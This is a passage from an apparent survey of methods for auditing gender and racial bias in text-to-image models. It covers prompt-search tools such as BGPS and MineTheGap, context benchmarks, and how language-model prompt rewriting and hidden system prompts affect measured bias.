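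### Search compared with templates and language models

Plitsis and colleagues tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two modified versions. The first modified version was trained further to draw groups in equal shares, using the method from *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023). The second uses DiffLens, a method from *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) that adjusts the model's internal features linked to gender or race while it generates an image.

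The team tested templates, ordinary language-model prompts, and prompts from Mistral, which they told to write prompts that appeared neutral but "subtly" biased the images toward one gender. Each source supplied 100 prompts. The team removed those that gave the gender away, generated 10 images for each of the others, and labelled the images with a separate classifier. The table gives the share of men in the images when the target was men, and the share of women when it was women. Templates and ordinary language-model prompts have no target, so the same prompts are used in both cases.

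| Prompts | Men, original | Men, fine-tuned | Men, DiffLens | Women, original | Women, fine-tuned | Women, DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 53% | 49% | 31% | 47% | 51% | 69% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Language model told to bias subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% | 46% | 41% | 65% |
| BGPS, λ = 10 | 76% | 64% | 45% | 43% | 42% | 67% |
| BGPS, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% | 66% | 42% | 71% |

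(The shares of men and women for the ordinary language-model prompts don't always add up to 100%, probably because some images had no face that the classifier could label.)

On the original model, asking Mistral for subtle bias raised the share of men from 69% to 85%, and BGPS raised it to 91%. BGPS made more difference for women, whom the model draws less often, reaching 66% compared with 46% from asking Mistral. With λ = 10, BGPS did worse for both genders than asking Mistral did.

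The increase from 53% men with templates to 91% with BGPS exaggerates how much the search adds, because the templates skew toward men for some occupations and toward women for others, and these skews cancel out in the average. Shen and colleagues used the same template and original model but measured the gap between the shares of men and women separately for each occupation. The average gap was 67 percentage points, or a split of about 84–16, so the templates had already exposed strong gender defaults.

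The comparison also doesn't account for computation. Building one BGPS prompt takes about 20,000 passes through the image generator. An ordinary image takes 50 steps, each with one or two passes, so the same computation would produce at least 200 images. An auditor could use those images to test 20 language-model prompts with ten images each and keep the most skewed. Plitsis and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether guiding the search token by token is better than generating many prompts and filtering them.

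### Debiasing that fits the template

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reduce bias, using 1,000 occupations in a single sentence, "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". The templates use the same sentence, and they gave 49% men on the fine-tuned model. This balanced result shows that the debiasing extends to other occupations in the training sentence. When Plitsis and colleagues used ordinary language-model prompts, the share of men rose to 59%, and BGPS found prompts that gave 76%.

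These figures suggest that the debiasing partly fits the template, but they don't prove it. The language model also chose different occupations, and BGPS deliberately selected prompts that produce men. Shen and colleagues provide better evidence from 40 web-image captions about occupations, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." They compared the average gap between groups before and after fine-tuning, where 0 means equal shares:

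| Prompts | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Race gap before | Race gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training template with new occupations | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Captions | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning removed 76% of the gender gap measured with the template but only 47% of the gap measured with captions. For race, the figures were 79% and 23%. The fine-tuned model became more balanced on wording it had not seen in training, but an auditor who used only the template would greatly overestimate the improvement.

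Detailed prompts may be harder to debias for reasons other than unfamiliar wording. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues included occupations with added styles and contexts in the training prompts, but the gender gap for such prompts still fell only from 0.41 to 0.31.

DiffLens had a different problem, overcorrection. In Shi and colleagues' own test, its images came within about three percentage points of an even gender split, averaged over four occupations. With the larger set of templates in the BGPS experiment, only 31% of its images showed men.

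Developers still check debiasing methods with similar sentences. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) tests robustness by replacing its main template with "a photo of a {profession}" and finds that the improvement remains. The check is useful, but the new template also names only an occupation, so the test doesn't show whether the method works when a prompt describes a whole scene.

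Prompts found by a search could also be used for training. Plitsis and colleagues trained two versions of the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps, one on BGPS prompts and the other on ordinary occupation prompts. They tested both on prompts from a search strongly weighted toward images of men (λ = 100). Men were shown in 47% of images from the version trained on BGPS prompts, compared with 71% from the other. The experiment covered only searches for men, so it doesn't show whether the extra training made the model more likely to generate women by default on other prompts.

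### Where the search fell short

BGPS did not always find the most skewed prompts. On the fine-tuned model, its search for prompts that produce women reached only 42% women, while the templates gave 51%. Failing to find bias this way is therefore weak evidence that a model has none left.

The results for race were also mixed. The classifier sorted faces into four groups, so equal shares would be 25% each. On the original model, BGPS raised the share of Black people to 27%, compared with 10% for templates and 6% for ordinary language-model prompts. Some of the prompts it found reflect ugly stereotypes, such as "a violent crime suspect in a police precinct". Others describe a jazz musician and a Baltimore police officer.

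On the fine-tuned model, the search for White people reached 40% or 41%, depending on λ. That was above the 28% for templates but below the 48% for ordinary language-model prompts, which involved no search. The search for Black people on the same model reached 19%, below the 23% for templates. With DiffLens, templates gave 40% Black people, while BGPS and the language model both gave 24% at every setting.

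Plitsis and colleagues also tested BGPS on newer models. The last column of this table gives the highest share BGPS reached with any value of λ, which slightly favours BGPS because it is the best of several results.

| Model | Target | Language model | Language model told to bias subtly | BGPS, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Men | 68% | 91% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Women | 28% | 44% | 64% |
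| Stable Diffusion XL | Men | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Women | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Flux | Men | 55% | 81% | 68% |
| Flux | Women | 42% | 68% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Men | 51% | 79% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Women | 31% | 47% | 36% |

On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the newest models in the test, telling Mistral to be subtly biased worked better than BGPS for both genders and took almost no computing time. To save computing time, the BGPS search on these two models used one noise pattern per candidate instead of ten, which makes the classifier's estimates less reliable. A full search might do better.

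### Effects of the added description

A search that chooses the occupation can increase the share of men in the images just by choosing mechanics. To separate the effect of the occupation from that of the rest of the prompt, Plitsis and colleagues fixed the occupation and let BGPS write only the words after it. They tested artists, doctors, engineers, librarians, nurses and scientists on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

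The BGPS search increased the share of the target gender for all six occupations. With ordinary language-model descriptions of engineers, 21% of the images showed women, and BGPS raised this to 68%. For nurses, it raised the share of men from 40% to 61%. This is the study's most convincing result because it shows that descriptions can reverse the usual gender majority for an occupation.

Some shorter additions also had a large effect. "Artist" alone gave 58% men, adding "focusing intently" gave 79%, and adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women. Words such as "computer" and "saxophone" often appeared in male-leaning prompts, while words such as "cozy" and "garden" often appeared in female-leaning ones. These lists show only which words appear together with a skew. "Garden" may appear because the prompt is about a gardener, so an auditor would need a minimal pair to test whether the word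 itself matters.

Individual prompts in the published lists are also weaker evidence than the averages, because each has only about ten images. When the prompt described a medical professional in a lab coat "holding a stethoscope", 67% of the images showed a man, but when it said "holding a clipboard" instead, 70% showed a woman. If both prompts had the same underlying gender split, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

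BGPS also worked beyond occupations. For prompts about activities, the language model alone gave 35% men and 35% women, and the search for men gave 73% and 7%. The result for prompts about a person with an object is misleading. The reported share of men rose from 10% to 54%, but the share of women also rose, from zero to 26%, and most of the images from the language model's prompts probably had no recognizable face. Much of the increase in men therefore comes from drawing more visible people. Among people with a recognized gender, the share of men fell from 100% to about 68%.

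### Fluent prompts and realistic prompts

The abstract on the ICML page describes the prompts as ones that "may be entered by a typical user". The main evidence for this is their perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If a prompt has N tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 70 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 70 equally likely options. Plitsis and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, and had GPT-5 rate the prompts, with higher scores for better ones. The perplexities in the table are for prompts targeting men on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

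| Prompts | Perplexity | Fluency | Coherence | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 96 | 4.24 | 4.62 | 3.80 |
| Language model | 71 | 3.69 | 3.88 | 3.76 |
| BGPS, λ = 10 | 53 | 3.54 | 3.67 | 2.82 |
| BGPS, λ = 100 | 129 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.60 |
| PEZ | 1,387 | 2.64 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

By perplexity, the BGPS prompts with λ = 10 are the most natural and the templates are less natural than ordinary language-model prompts. GPT-5 ranked these sets of prompts in the opposite order on all three qualities. It also rated the strongest BGPS prompts only slightly more fluent than the PEZ prompts, although the PEZ prompts had more than ten times the perplexity. The 20-token limit probably contributes to the low ratings, because it cuts some prompts off mid-phrase, as in "holding a chisel and".

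Neither measure compares the prompts with what users write. Perplexity is low for ordinary, predictable sentences, but many prompts in old user logs are lists of keywords. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* that about 77% of the prompts in their copy of DiffusionDB contained a comma and 22% contained "artstation", the name of an art website. A prompt full of such keywords could easily have a higher perplexity than a sentence no user would write, so a fluent prompt is not necessarily realistic.

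The search can also make prompts less neutral. Naming a gender is the easiest way to raise the classifier's estimate, so a stronger search is more likely to produce attribute leaks. On the three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, at most 1% of ordinary language-model prompts revealed the gender, compared with 10% to 22% of BGPS prompts at λ = 100. On Stable Diffusion XL, the rate reached 36% when the search targeted women at λ = 200.

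Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to help remove these prompts before generating the images for the main comparison. But one of their published examples of subtle bias describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another prompt mentions the person's breasts. If similar wording remained in the prompts they counted, the shares for BGPS would be too high.

Gendered clothing is harder to classify. One prompt that produced female engineers puts the person in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl". It doesn't state a gender, but few people would be surprised to see a woman in the picture. The result is better evidence of whom the model draws in dresses than of how it draws engineers.

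### MineTheGap and its genetic search

*MineTheGap* uses a genetic algorithm to improve a set of whole prompts instead of building one token by token. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes altered copies of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, first writes 15 short prompts. The program scores each one and keeps the five with the strongest bias. Llama then writes two altered versions of each. For "a photo of a doctor", these might be "A photo of a nurse in uniform" and "A dentist in a clinic". Five new random prompts bring the total back to 15, which stops the search from concentrating too early on one subject.

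To score a prompt, the generator draws 15 images, and Llama writes 15 variations that fill in details the prompt leaves open, such as "a photo of a female doctor". CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as comparable lists of numbers, measures the similarity of every image to every variation. The score then combines two numbers:

- For each variation, the program finds the most similar image. It takes the fourth-lowest of these 15 similarities, which is low if several variations have no good match among the images.
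- For each image, it finds the most similar variation and again takes the fourth-lowest similarity. This number is low if several images show something that none of the variations describe.

The score is the average of the two numbers divided by the average similarity of all image–variation pairs. A lower score means more bias.

A smaller, invented example has two variations, "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and two images, and the program takes the lowest similarity instead of the fourth-lowest. A correct match has a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong match 0.24. If both images show men, the best match for the female doctor is only 0.24, so the score is ((0.24 + 0.30) / 2) / 0.27 = 1.00. If one image shows a woman, both variations have a good match and the score is 0.30 / 0.27 = 1.11.

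The score doesn't measure any group's share of the images, but the unmatched variations show what is missing. For "A photo of a doctor", Flux Schnell's images all showed men, so the variation with a female doctor had no good match.

To validate the score, *MineTheGap* ranks 40 occupations by how biased Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of them are, and compares this ranking with one based on how unequal each occupation's gender split is in the US workforce. The rank correlation is 0.72, where 1 means the same order. An earlier method by Luccioni and colleagues reached 0.68, and OpenBias reached 0.64.

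With only 40 occupations, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Using CLIP also gave a higher correlation than two alternatives, which scored 0.63 and 0.62 on the same test. The test used fixed variations that combined gender and race, whereas in an actual search Llama writes the variations. It therefore shows that the score can detect known demographic biases when the variations cover them, but not that Llama will always write suitable ones.

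In a user study of the complete method, participants saw two prompts with 15 images each and chose the set that seemed less biased in details the prompt didn't specify. One prompt came from the search and the other was random. The study collected 30 answers for each of 40 such pairs. A majority judged the search's prompt less biased in only four pairs, so the method finds prompts whose images people see as lacking variety. The difference between the two prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with people's choices. This figure may be slightly high, because the cut-off that *MineTheGap* uses gave the highest correlation of those tested in this same study.

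Unlike the BGPS experiments, *MineTheGap* tests whether its search works better than trying random prompts. The random baseline used 15 new prompts in each of 25 rounds and kept the best score so far. The genetic search consistently found lower scores on all four models tested.

Most of what the search found has little to do with demographics. The images most often lacked variety in their settings, followed by nature. Flux Schnell, for example, always put a playing dog on grass. An auditor interested in people has to tell Llama to write prompts about people and to vary their gender, race and age. With such instructions, the search found prompts for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only male firefighters and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only White toddlers with light hair.

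Using the variations to decide what to look for can reveal biases that OpenBias misses. For a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions, OpenBias's questions covered the person's gender, age and activity, but the images showed no person. The variations revealed that the images also lacked children and varied locations. These examples show that OpenBias can miss biases, but *MineTheGap* selected them to illustrate its own advantages. Its search also can't identify a missing detail if Llama never mentions it or CLIP can't recognize it.

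### Access and cost

The methods require different levels of access to the image generator. PEZ calculates how a small change in the prompt would affect the activations, which requires running the model's computations backward. BGPS only reads the activations, but it also requires a classifier trained for each attribute and generator, and a language model whose token probabilities are accessible. An outside auditor can meet these requirements with open models such as Flux, but usually not with a commercial service that returns only finished images.

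*MineTheGap* needs only the finished images, so an auditor could in principle use it on a commercial generator, but it needs a large number of them. With 15 prompts per round and 15 images per prompt, a search of 25 rounds takes 5,625 images, and the main experiments ran 50 searches per model. BGPS takes about 2.4 minutes per prompt on an H100 graphics processor, or about four hours for 100 prompts. Asking a language model for subtly biased prompts requires no special access, and the auditor has to generate only the images used in the final count.

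### Existence and frequency

A search can show that a model has a strong default for a particular prompt, if the prompt is neutral and the auditor confirms the result with enough new images. One such prompt disproves a claim that the developer has removed the bias everywhere, and it gives the developer something specific to fix.

BGPS's figure of 91% men doesn't show how often users encounter the bias. It would be the same whether prompts like the ones BGPS found made up a tenth of all requests or one in a million. As with the scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the selection itself raises the percentage. The P(prompt) in the BGPS score is the probability that Mistral would write that sentence after being told to describe a person without mentioning gender, not how common the prompt is among users. To estimate how often users encounter the bias, an auditor would need to know what they ask for.

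## Adding context to a prompt, by the auditor or by the system

A bare template such as "a photo of a nurse" gives no place or activity, but real requests often do. An auditor can add such context to see whether a default found with the template also appears in ordinary scenes. In many image generators, a language model also adds context to the prompt before the image model draws anything, and auditors may never see what it added.

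### Occupations in familiar and unfamiliar places

Kolli and colleagues built ContextBench, a prompt set that covers 92 occupations in three conditions. The first is a plain template, "a photo of a [occupation]". The second places the person somewhere that suits the job, such as a doctor in a clinic. The third keeps the wording of the second but changes the setting to an everyday place unrelated to the job, such as a laundromat or a metro platform. If a model still draws a white coat on a doctor in a laundromat, the coat is due to the word "doctor" rather than the setting.

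GPT-4o-mini suggested the places and activities. The team then removed by hand anything rare, implausible or likely to induce a stereotype, as well as contexts that depend heavily on one culture. Each occupation has 18 prompts: five basic prompts, two paraphrases of each, and three versions that swap in a different place or activity. Four models (Flux.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) generated ten images for each of the 1,656 prompts, or 66,240 images in all.

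GPT-5-mini labelled the images for 30 attributes, including gender, clothing, weather and camera angle. Three people also judged 120 sets of ten images, and their consensus matched the automatic labels about 83% of the time.

The team calculated a Bias Intensity score for each attribute. It uses the same formula as the severity score in *OpenBias*, so it is 0 if all the labels are equally common and 1 if every image has the same label. The name is a little misleading, since the score measures only how concentrated the labels are. Bakers who always wear aprons raise it just as much as mechanics who are always men, and Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which is a harmful stereotype takes a separate judgement.

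### Two averages that moved in opposite directions

When the team pooled the images of all 92 occupations, average Bias Intensity rose from 0.452 without context to 0.499 in unrelated contexts. When they scored each occupation separately and averaged the scores, the average fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

An invented example with two occupations shows how both can be true. Without context, a model draws every baker in warm colours and every surgeon in cool ones. When the prompt places them in a park, the model uses warm colours for 80% of the images of each occupation.

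| Prompt | Bakers in warm colours | Surgeons in warm colours | Score per occupation, averaged | Score for pooled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| In a park | 80% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The images of each occupation have become more varied, but the two occupations now look alike, so the pooled images are more uniform. Kolli and colleagues interpret their own result this way, with unrelated contexts pulling different occupations toward a shared default.

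The rise in the pooled score is therefore not evidence that stereotypes about particular jobs became stronger. For attributes of people, the pooled score rose from 0.457 to 0.499, while the average for separate occupations fell from 0.757 to 0.721. The largest pooled increase, from 0.430 to 0.524, was for attributes of the scene, as would be expected if people in different occupations were shown in the same settings, such as parks and supermarkets.

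A contextual prompt differs from the plain template in length and sentence structure as well as setting. The related and unrelated prompts have the same structure, so comparing them tests the effect of the setting more cleanly. The pooled score was 0.072 higher in unrelated contexts than in related ones, probably because courtrooms and cockpits distinguish occupations from one another in a way that supermarkets don't.

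### How stable the gender defaults were

Some gender defaults barely changed with the setting. Across all three conditions, women made up 98% to 100% of dancers, depending on the model, and 99% of nurses. Men made up 94% to 100% of mechanics. For nurses, the share of women differed by only 2.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest conditions, averaged over the four models. For jobs like these, findings from a bare template seem to hold in ordinary scenes.

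However, these are among the most stable of the 96,310 labels the team evaluated. The team ranked labels by a consistency score, which is how common a label is (in per cent) divided by one plus its range across conditions (in percentage points). Only labels that are both very common and very stable score highly.

Occupations with weaker gender defaults were sometimes less stable. Men made up 83% of scientists on Stable Diffusion XL and 82% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and both shares changed significantly with context. Women made up 86% of housekeepers on Flux, and that share also changed significantly. The design could miss moderate shifts, because each model generated only about 30 images of each occupation without context.

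Kolli and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the exact wording, which had a large effect in the 2022 studies of language models. They compared the paraphrases and the alternative places and activities for every combination of occupation and label, and found no significant difference in 93.3% of cases.

This looks like strong evidence that wording hardly matters, but most of the labels are too rare to test. The average label appears in only 1.2% of the images without context, or about one in 80, and each prompt has ten images. Such a label will be missing from most sets of ten, whatever the wording. The results for different kinds of attributes show the problem:

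| Attributes of | How common the average label is | Cases with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3% | 95.0% |
| People | 1.8% | 92.1% |
| Camera | 23.5% | 64.9% |

The camera labels are common enough for a meaningful test, and about a third of them changed with the prompt. The team favours the explanation that wording affects the framing of a picture more than the person in it. Another possible explanation is that differences are easier to detect in common labels. Gender labels are common too, so a separate figure for gender would help to decide between the two explanations.

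Even for common labels, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two prompts are equivalent. If one prompt gives five women in ten images and its paraphrase gives eight, the difference is not significant, yet a real gap of 30 points would matter a great deal. To show that wording makes no practical difference, an auditor would have to choose the largest gap they would ignore, say five points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within five points of zero. That would take far more than ten images per prompt.

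### From "A botanist" to a full description

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, made prompts longer in stages. Their benchmark is COMPBIAS, or SocBiasBench in the ICLR version of *Aligned but Stereotypical*. It has 1,024 prompts, made from 256 occupations at four levels:

1. An occupation alone, such as "A botanist".
2. An occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "An Asian botanist".
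3. The same with an activity, such as "An Asian botanist is listening to music".
4. A long description that a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote from the occupation alone.

Eight models generated ten images for each prompt. A vision-language model then labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score runs from 0, when the labels for an attribute have equal shares, to 1, for the greatest skew. It leaves out any attribute that the prompt states.

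The table gives the scores by level for the six models with a published breakdown, with InternVL3 as the image judge. The last two models use a language model to process the prompt.

| Model | Occupation | With attribute | With attribute and activity | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
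| Flux.1 dev | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| Flux.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

All six models scored higher with the long descriptions than with the occupations alone, by between 0.022 and 0.088. The exact increases are a little uncertain. For Qwen-Image, a separate breakdown by attribute gives an average of 0.908 for the long descriptions instead of 0.881, and for SANA 1.5 the four attributes average about 0.865 instead of 0.878. Both averages are still above the models' scores for the occupations alone.

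The two middle levels are harder to interpret because their prompts name an attribute, which the score then leaves out. The score for "a female civil engineer" omits gender, so it averages a different set of attributes from the score for "a civil engineer". Park and colleagues argue that naming one attribute strengthens the defaults for others, and report that female civil engineers were often White women with blonde hair. They may well be right, but part of the increase in the score could come from averaging different attributes.

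Comparing the occupations alone with the long descriptions avoids this problem, because neither is supposed to state an attribute, but many of the descriptions do. Qwen2.5 turned "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard, and "a credit analyst" into a young woman in her late twenties. Park and colleagues rightly present these added details as evidence that expanding a prompt can add demographic assumptions. The added details also make the scores for the long descriptions a poor measure of the image model's own defaults.

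Using a single long description for each occupation can also make an audit overstate gender skew. Suppose an image model draws equal numbers of men and women for every occupation when the prompt doesn't specify gender, but the language model writes "he" into half of the descriptions and "she" into the other half. Each description then produces ten people of the same gender. An auditor who scores each prompt separately will find extreme skew, even though half of the people across all the images are women. If the language model wrote a new description for every image, much of the variety within each occupation would return.

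### Ordinary contexts and chosen words

The choice of contexts may explain why defaults stayed stable in ContextBench but shifted under automated search. Kolli and colleagues sampled ordinary contexts for ContextBench and removed those likely to induce stereotypes. Plitsis and colleagues searched for words with a large effect, and found that adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men among scientists from 65% to 95%.

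Both results can be correct if most contexts have small effects and a few have large ones. If the effects of different contexts on the share of men followed a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, about 95% of contexts would change the share by less than 16 points. But the strongest of 1,000 contexts, which a search is designed to find, would typically raise it by about 26 points.

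ContextBench mostly adds places and activities, while the search often added descriptions of a person's manner or appearance, which may be more closely associated with gender. The models also differed, and many of the search results come from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The long descriptions in COMPBIAS fall between the two. COMPBIAS neither searched for words that would increase the skew nor removed them, and Qwen2.5 added many details of clothing and expression. Users' prompts are probably more like these descriptions than like ContextBench's filtered lists. ContextBench is therefore good evidence that strong defaults persist through ordinary changes of scene, but it probably underestimates how much context matters in real requests.

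### Rewriting before the image model draws

A commercial service may rewrite an auditor's controlled template before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, explains that when a language model such as GPT-5.5 uses the image tool, it automatically revises the prompt. In one example, the user asks for a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, and adds that both animals are cute and that the style is heartwarming. The same process could add a gender or an age to a prompt for a picture of a nurse, although the guide has no example with people.

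If the language model can rewrite a prompt p in several ways, the share of men that users see is

b(p) = Σ q(r | p) · g(r)

Here q(r | p) is the probability that the language model rewrites p as r, and g(r) is the share of men the image model draws for r. Suppose the rewritten versions of "a pilot" contain "he" 60% of the time, "she" 10% of the time and no hint of gender 30% of the time. If the image model follows the pronouns and draws 80% men when gender is unspecified, the overall share of men is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 84%.

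An auditor who generated 100 images from a single rewritten prompt would get about 100%, 0% or 80% men, depending on which version the language model wrote. The auditor therefore has to repeat the whole request, including the rewriting, many times. Fixing the image seed doesn't help, because it doesn't affect what the language model writes.

Rewriting also changes what a minimal pair shows. If an auditor compares "car" with "car for women", the language model might add a pastel colour to the second prompt only. The users' words would still have caused the difference, and users would see it, but the stereotype would come from the language model, not the image model.

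Auditors can often trace such differences, because OpenAI returns the revised prompt with the image. They can count how often the revised prompts mention gender, age or ethnicity, and check whether the images match them. They can also bypass the separate language model. According to OpenAI's newer guide for its GPT Image 2.5 models, a developer can call the image model directly or let a language model such as GPT-6 Astra call it. Auditors could send the same templates both ways to estimate how much the language model contributes, though the image model may still process the prompt in ways they can't see.

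This choice was not available with DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model that Microsoft offered until March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a language model revised every request, partly to make the images more diverse, and customers could not turn this off. The revised text varied from one request to the next. An audit of DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's service therefore tested the image model together with revisions meant to diversify its output. The results were relevant to users but could not show what the image model would have drawn from the template alone.

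### Instructions the user never sees

Some image generators use a language model without producing a revised prompt. In Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, the language model turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that guides the image model. The developers also give the language model a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, which affects the embedding. Qwen-Image's system prompt is a request for details such as the colours, shapes and positions of objects, and doesn't mention gender or race.

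Park and colleagues tested whether such instructions add demographic assumptions anyway. They measured how closely the embedding of each occupation resembles those of gendered words:

gender association = cos(male words, occupation) − cos(female words, occupation)

The cosine similarity, cos, is higher when two embeddings are more alike. "Male words" stands for the average embedding of "man", "he" and similar words, and "female words" for the average embedding of their female equivalents. A positive result means the occupation is closer to the male words. Removing the system prompt consistently weakened these associations.

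The team also had the language model write a text for each neutral prompt. The texts often mentioned gender with the default system prompt, and much less often without it. The demographic attributes in the texts matched those in the generated images 64% of the time.

The 64% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The image model doesn't necessarily receive the written text, which Park and colleagues describe as a diagnostic probe. Some agreement would also occur by chance. For instance, if 70% of the texts described men and 75% of the images showed men, the two would agree on gender 60% of the time even if they were unrelated. The study doesn't report the agreement expected by chance, so it's unclear how much of the 64% reflects a real connection.

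A more direct test is to remove the system prompt and measure bias in the images, and this had a small effect. For prompts with only an occupation, the bias score fell from 0.845 to 0.832 on SANA 1.5 and from 0.848 to 0.844 on Qwen-Image. With their system prompts, these two models averaged about 0.054 higher than the four models in the table that don't use a language model. Removing the system prompts closed only about a sixth of that gap.

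Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as the training data or the language model itself. The gap also depends on how the team measured it. When GPT-4o judged the images, Flux.1 Kontext, which has no language model, scored 0.886 and SANA 1.5 scored 0.859. When the age groups covered only adults, SANA 1.5 scored slightly lower than both Flux.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It is too early to conclude that using a language model generally makes an image generator more biased.

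When a system adds hidden instructions, an auditor's template fixes only the user's part of the input. If a developer changes the system prompt, the same template may give different results with the same image model. Anyone can inspect the system prompt of an open model and record it with the results. With a closed service, an auditor can record only the date and the version, and a repeat of the audit may test a different system.

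### Rewriting to increase diversity

Language models can also make images less stereotypical. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) asked four language models to consider which biases a prompt might trigger and then rewrite it, usually as four different prompts. Peinl tested 41 prompts on three image generators, with four images for each version of a prompt, and left out commercial generators because many already modify prompts.

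The table shows results for 14 jobs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which tends to depict people in nine of the jobs as male and in the other five as female. The last column counts the jobs for which none of the four images showed the less common gender.

| Prompts | Men | Non-white people | Jobs missing a gender (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.0% | 25.4% | 12 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 53.4% | 56.9% | 1 |
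| Rewritten by Claude | 55.9% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Rewritten by Llama | 54.1% | 47.5% | 7 |
| Rewritten by Mistral | 50.9% | 56.1% | 2 |

The share of non-white people roughly doubled. Again, the overall share of men doesn't reflect much of the change in gender. Llama's prompts gave a slightly more balanced share than Claude's (54.1% men against 55.9%), but half of the jobs still lacked one gender, compared with none for Claude's. The counts are rough because there were only four images per job, but a fall from 12 to 0 or 1 is too large to be chance.

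Park and colleagues also tried rewriting the user's prompt, with almost no benefit: the bias score went from 0.859 to 0.850 on Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.862 on SANA 1.5. In their example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't describe a particular person. Peinl found that ChatGPT and Claude often did better because they described specific, visible features instead of just adding "diverse". Writing four prompts also allowed each image to show a different kind of person. These differences in the prompts may explain the different results, but the two studies also used different image generators, so they don't isolate the cause.

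Park and colleagues had more success changing the system prompt. Their method, FairPro, has the generator's own language model identify stereotypes a prompt might produce and write a new system prompt to counteract them. On prompts that specified only an occupation, this lowered the bias score from 0.859 to 0.804 on Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.746 on SANA 1.5. Using the same fairness instruction for every prompt raised the scores to 0.880 and 0.872. An auditor therefore can't assume that a system is less biased because its instructions call for fairness.

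Rewriting a prompt can also override what the user wanted. In Peinl's test, Mistral's rewrites specified women in three of four images of a king of England. The language models had more trouble with detailed prompts. Given a prompt for a soldier with a gun, they flagged the gun as a problem. They also missed some biases. None predicted that "an emotional person" would produce mostly women, so their rewrites varied the person's age and ethnicity but did little about gender.

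A system like this could do very well in an audit that uses short occupation templates, since those are the prompts it handles best. The image model's defaults would be unchanged, and they could reappear whenever the language model didn't rewrite a prompt or its rewrite didn't address a bias. To check for this, an auditor would need to include detailed prompts and less familiar subjects, and to test the image model without the rewriting if possible.

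### Photos, storyboards and comics

The words "a photo of" also add context to a prompt. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared photos with storyboards and four-panel comics. Its 140 short scenarios, half in English and half in Korean, came from BBG, a bias benchmark for language models. Each describes two people without specifying who did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with an app, and one of them is struggling. An image is stereotypical if it shows the grandfather struggling and "counter-biased" if it shows the grandson struggling.

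Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google generated each scenario as photos, storyboards and comics, and team members labelled the images by hand. Bias appeared in 25.9% of the photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. The team concludes that storyboards and comics reveal biases that are less visible in photos.

The full results support a more complicated conclusion. The table shows simple averages over the four models and two languages, which differ slightly from the headline figures.

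| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased, as a share of non-neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

The models produced more biased images in comics than in photos, but counter-biased images increased even more. A single photo of two people with a phone can leave open who is struggling, while a comic has to tell a story, so it usually assigns the roles. When the models did assign them, they followed the stereotype 70% of the time in photos and 54% of the time in comics.

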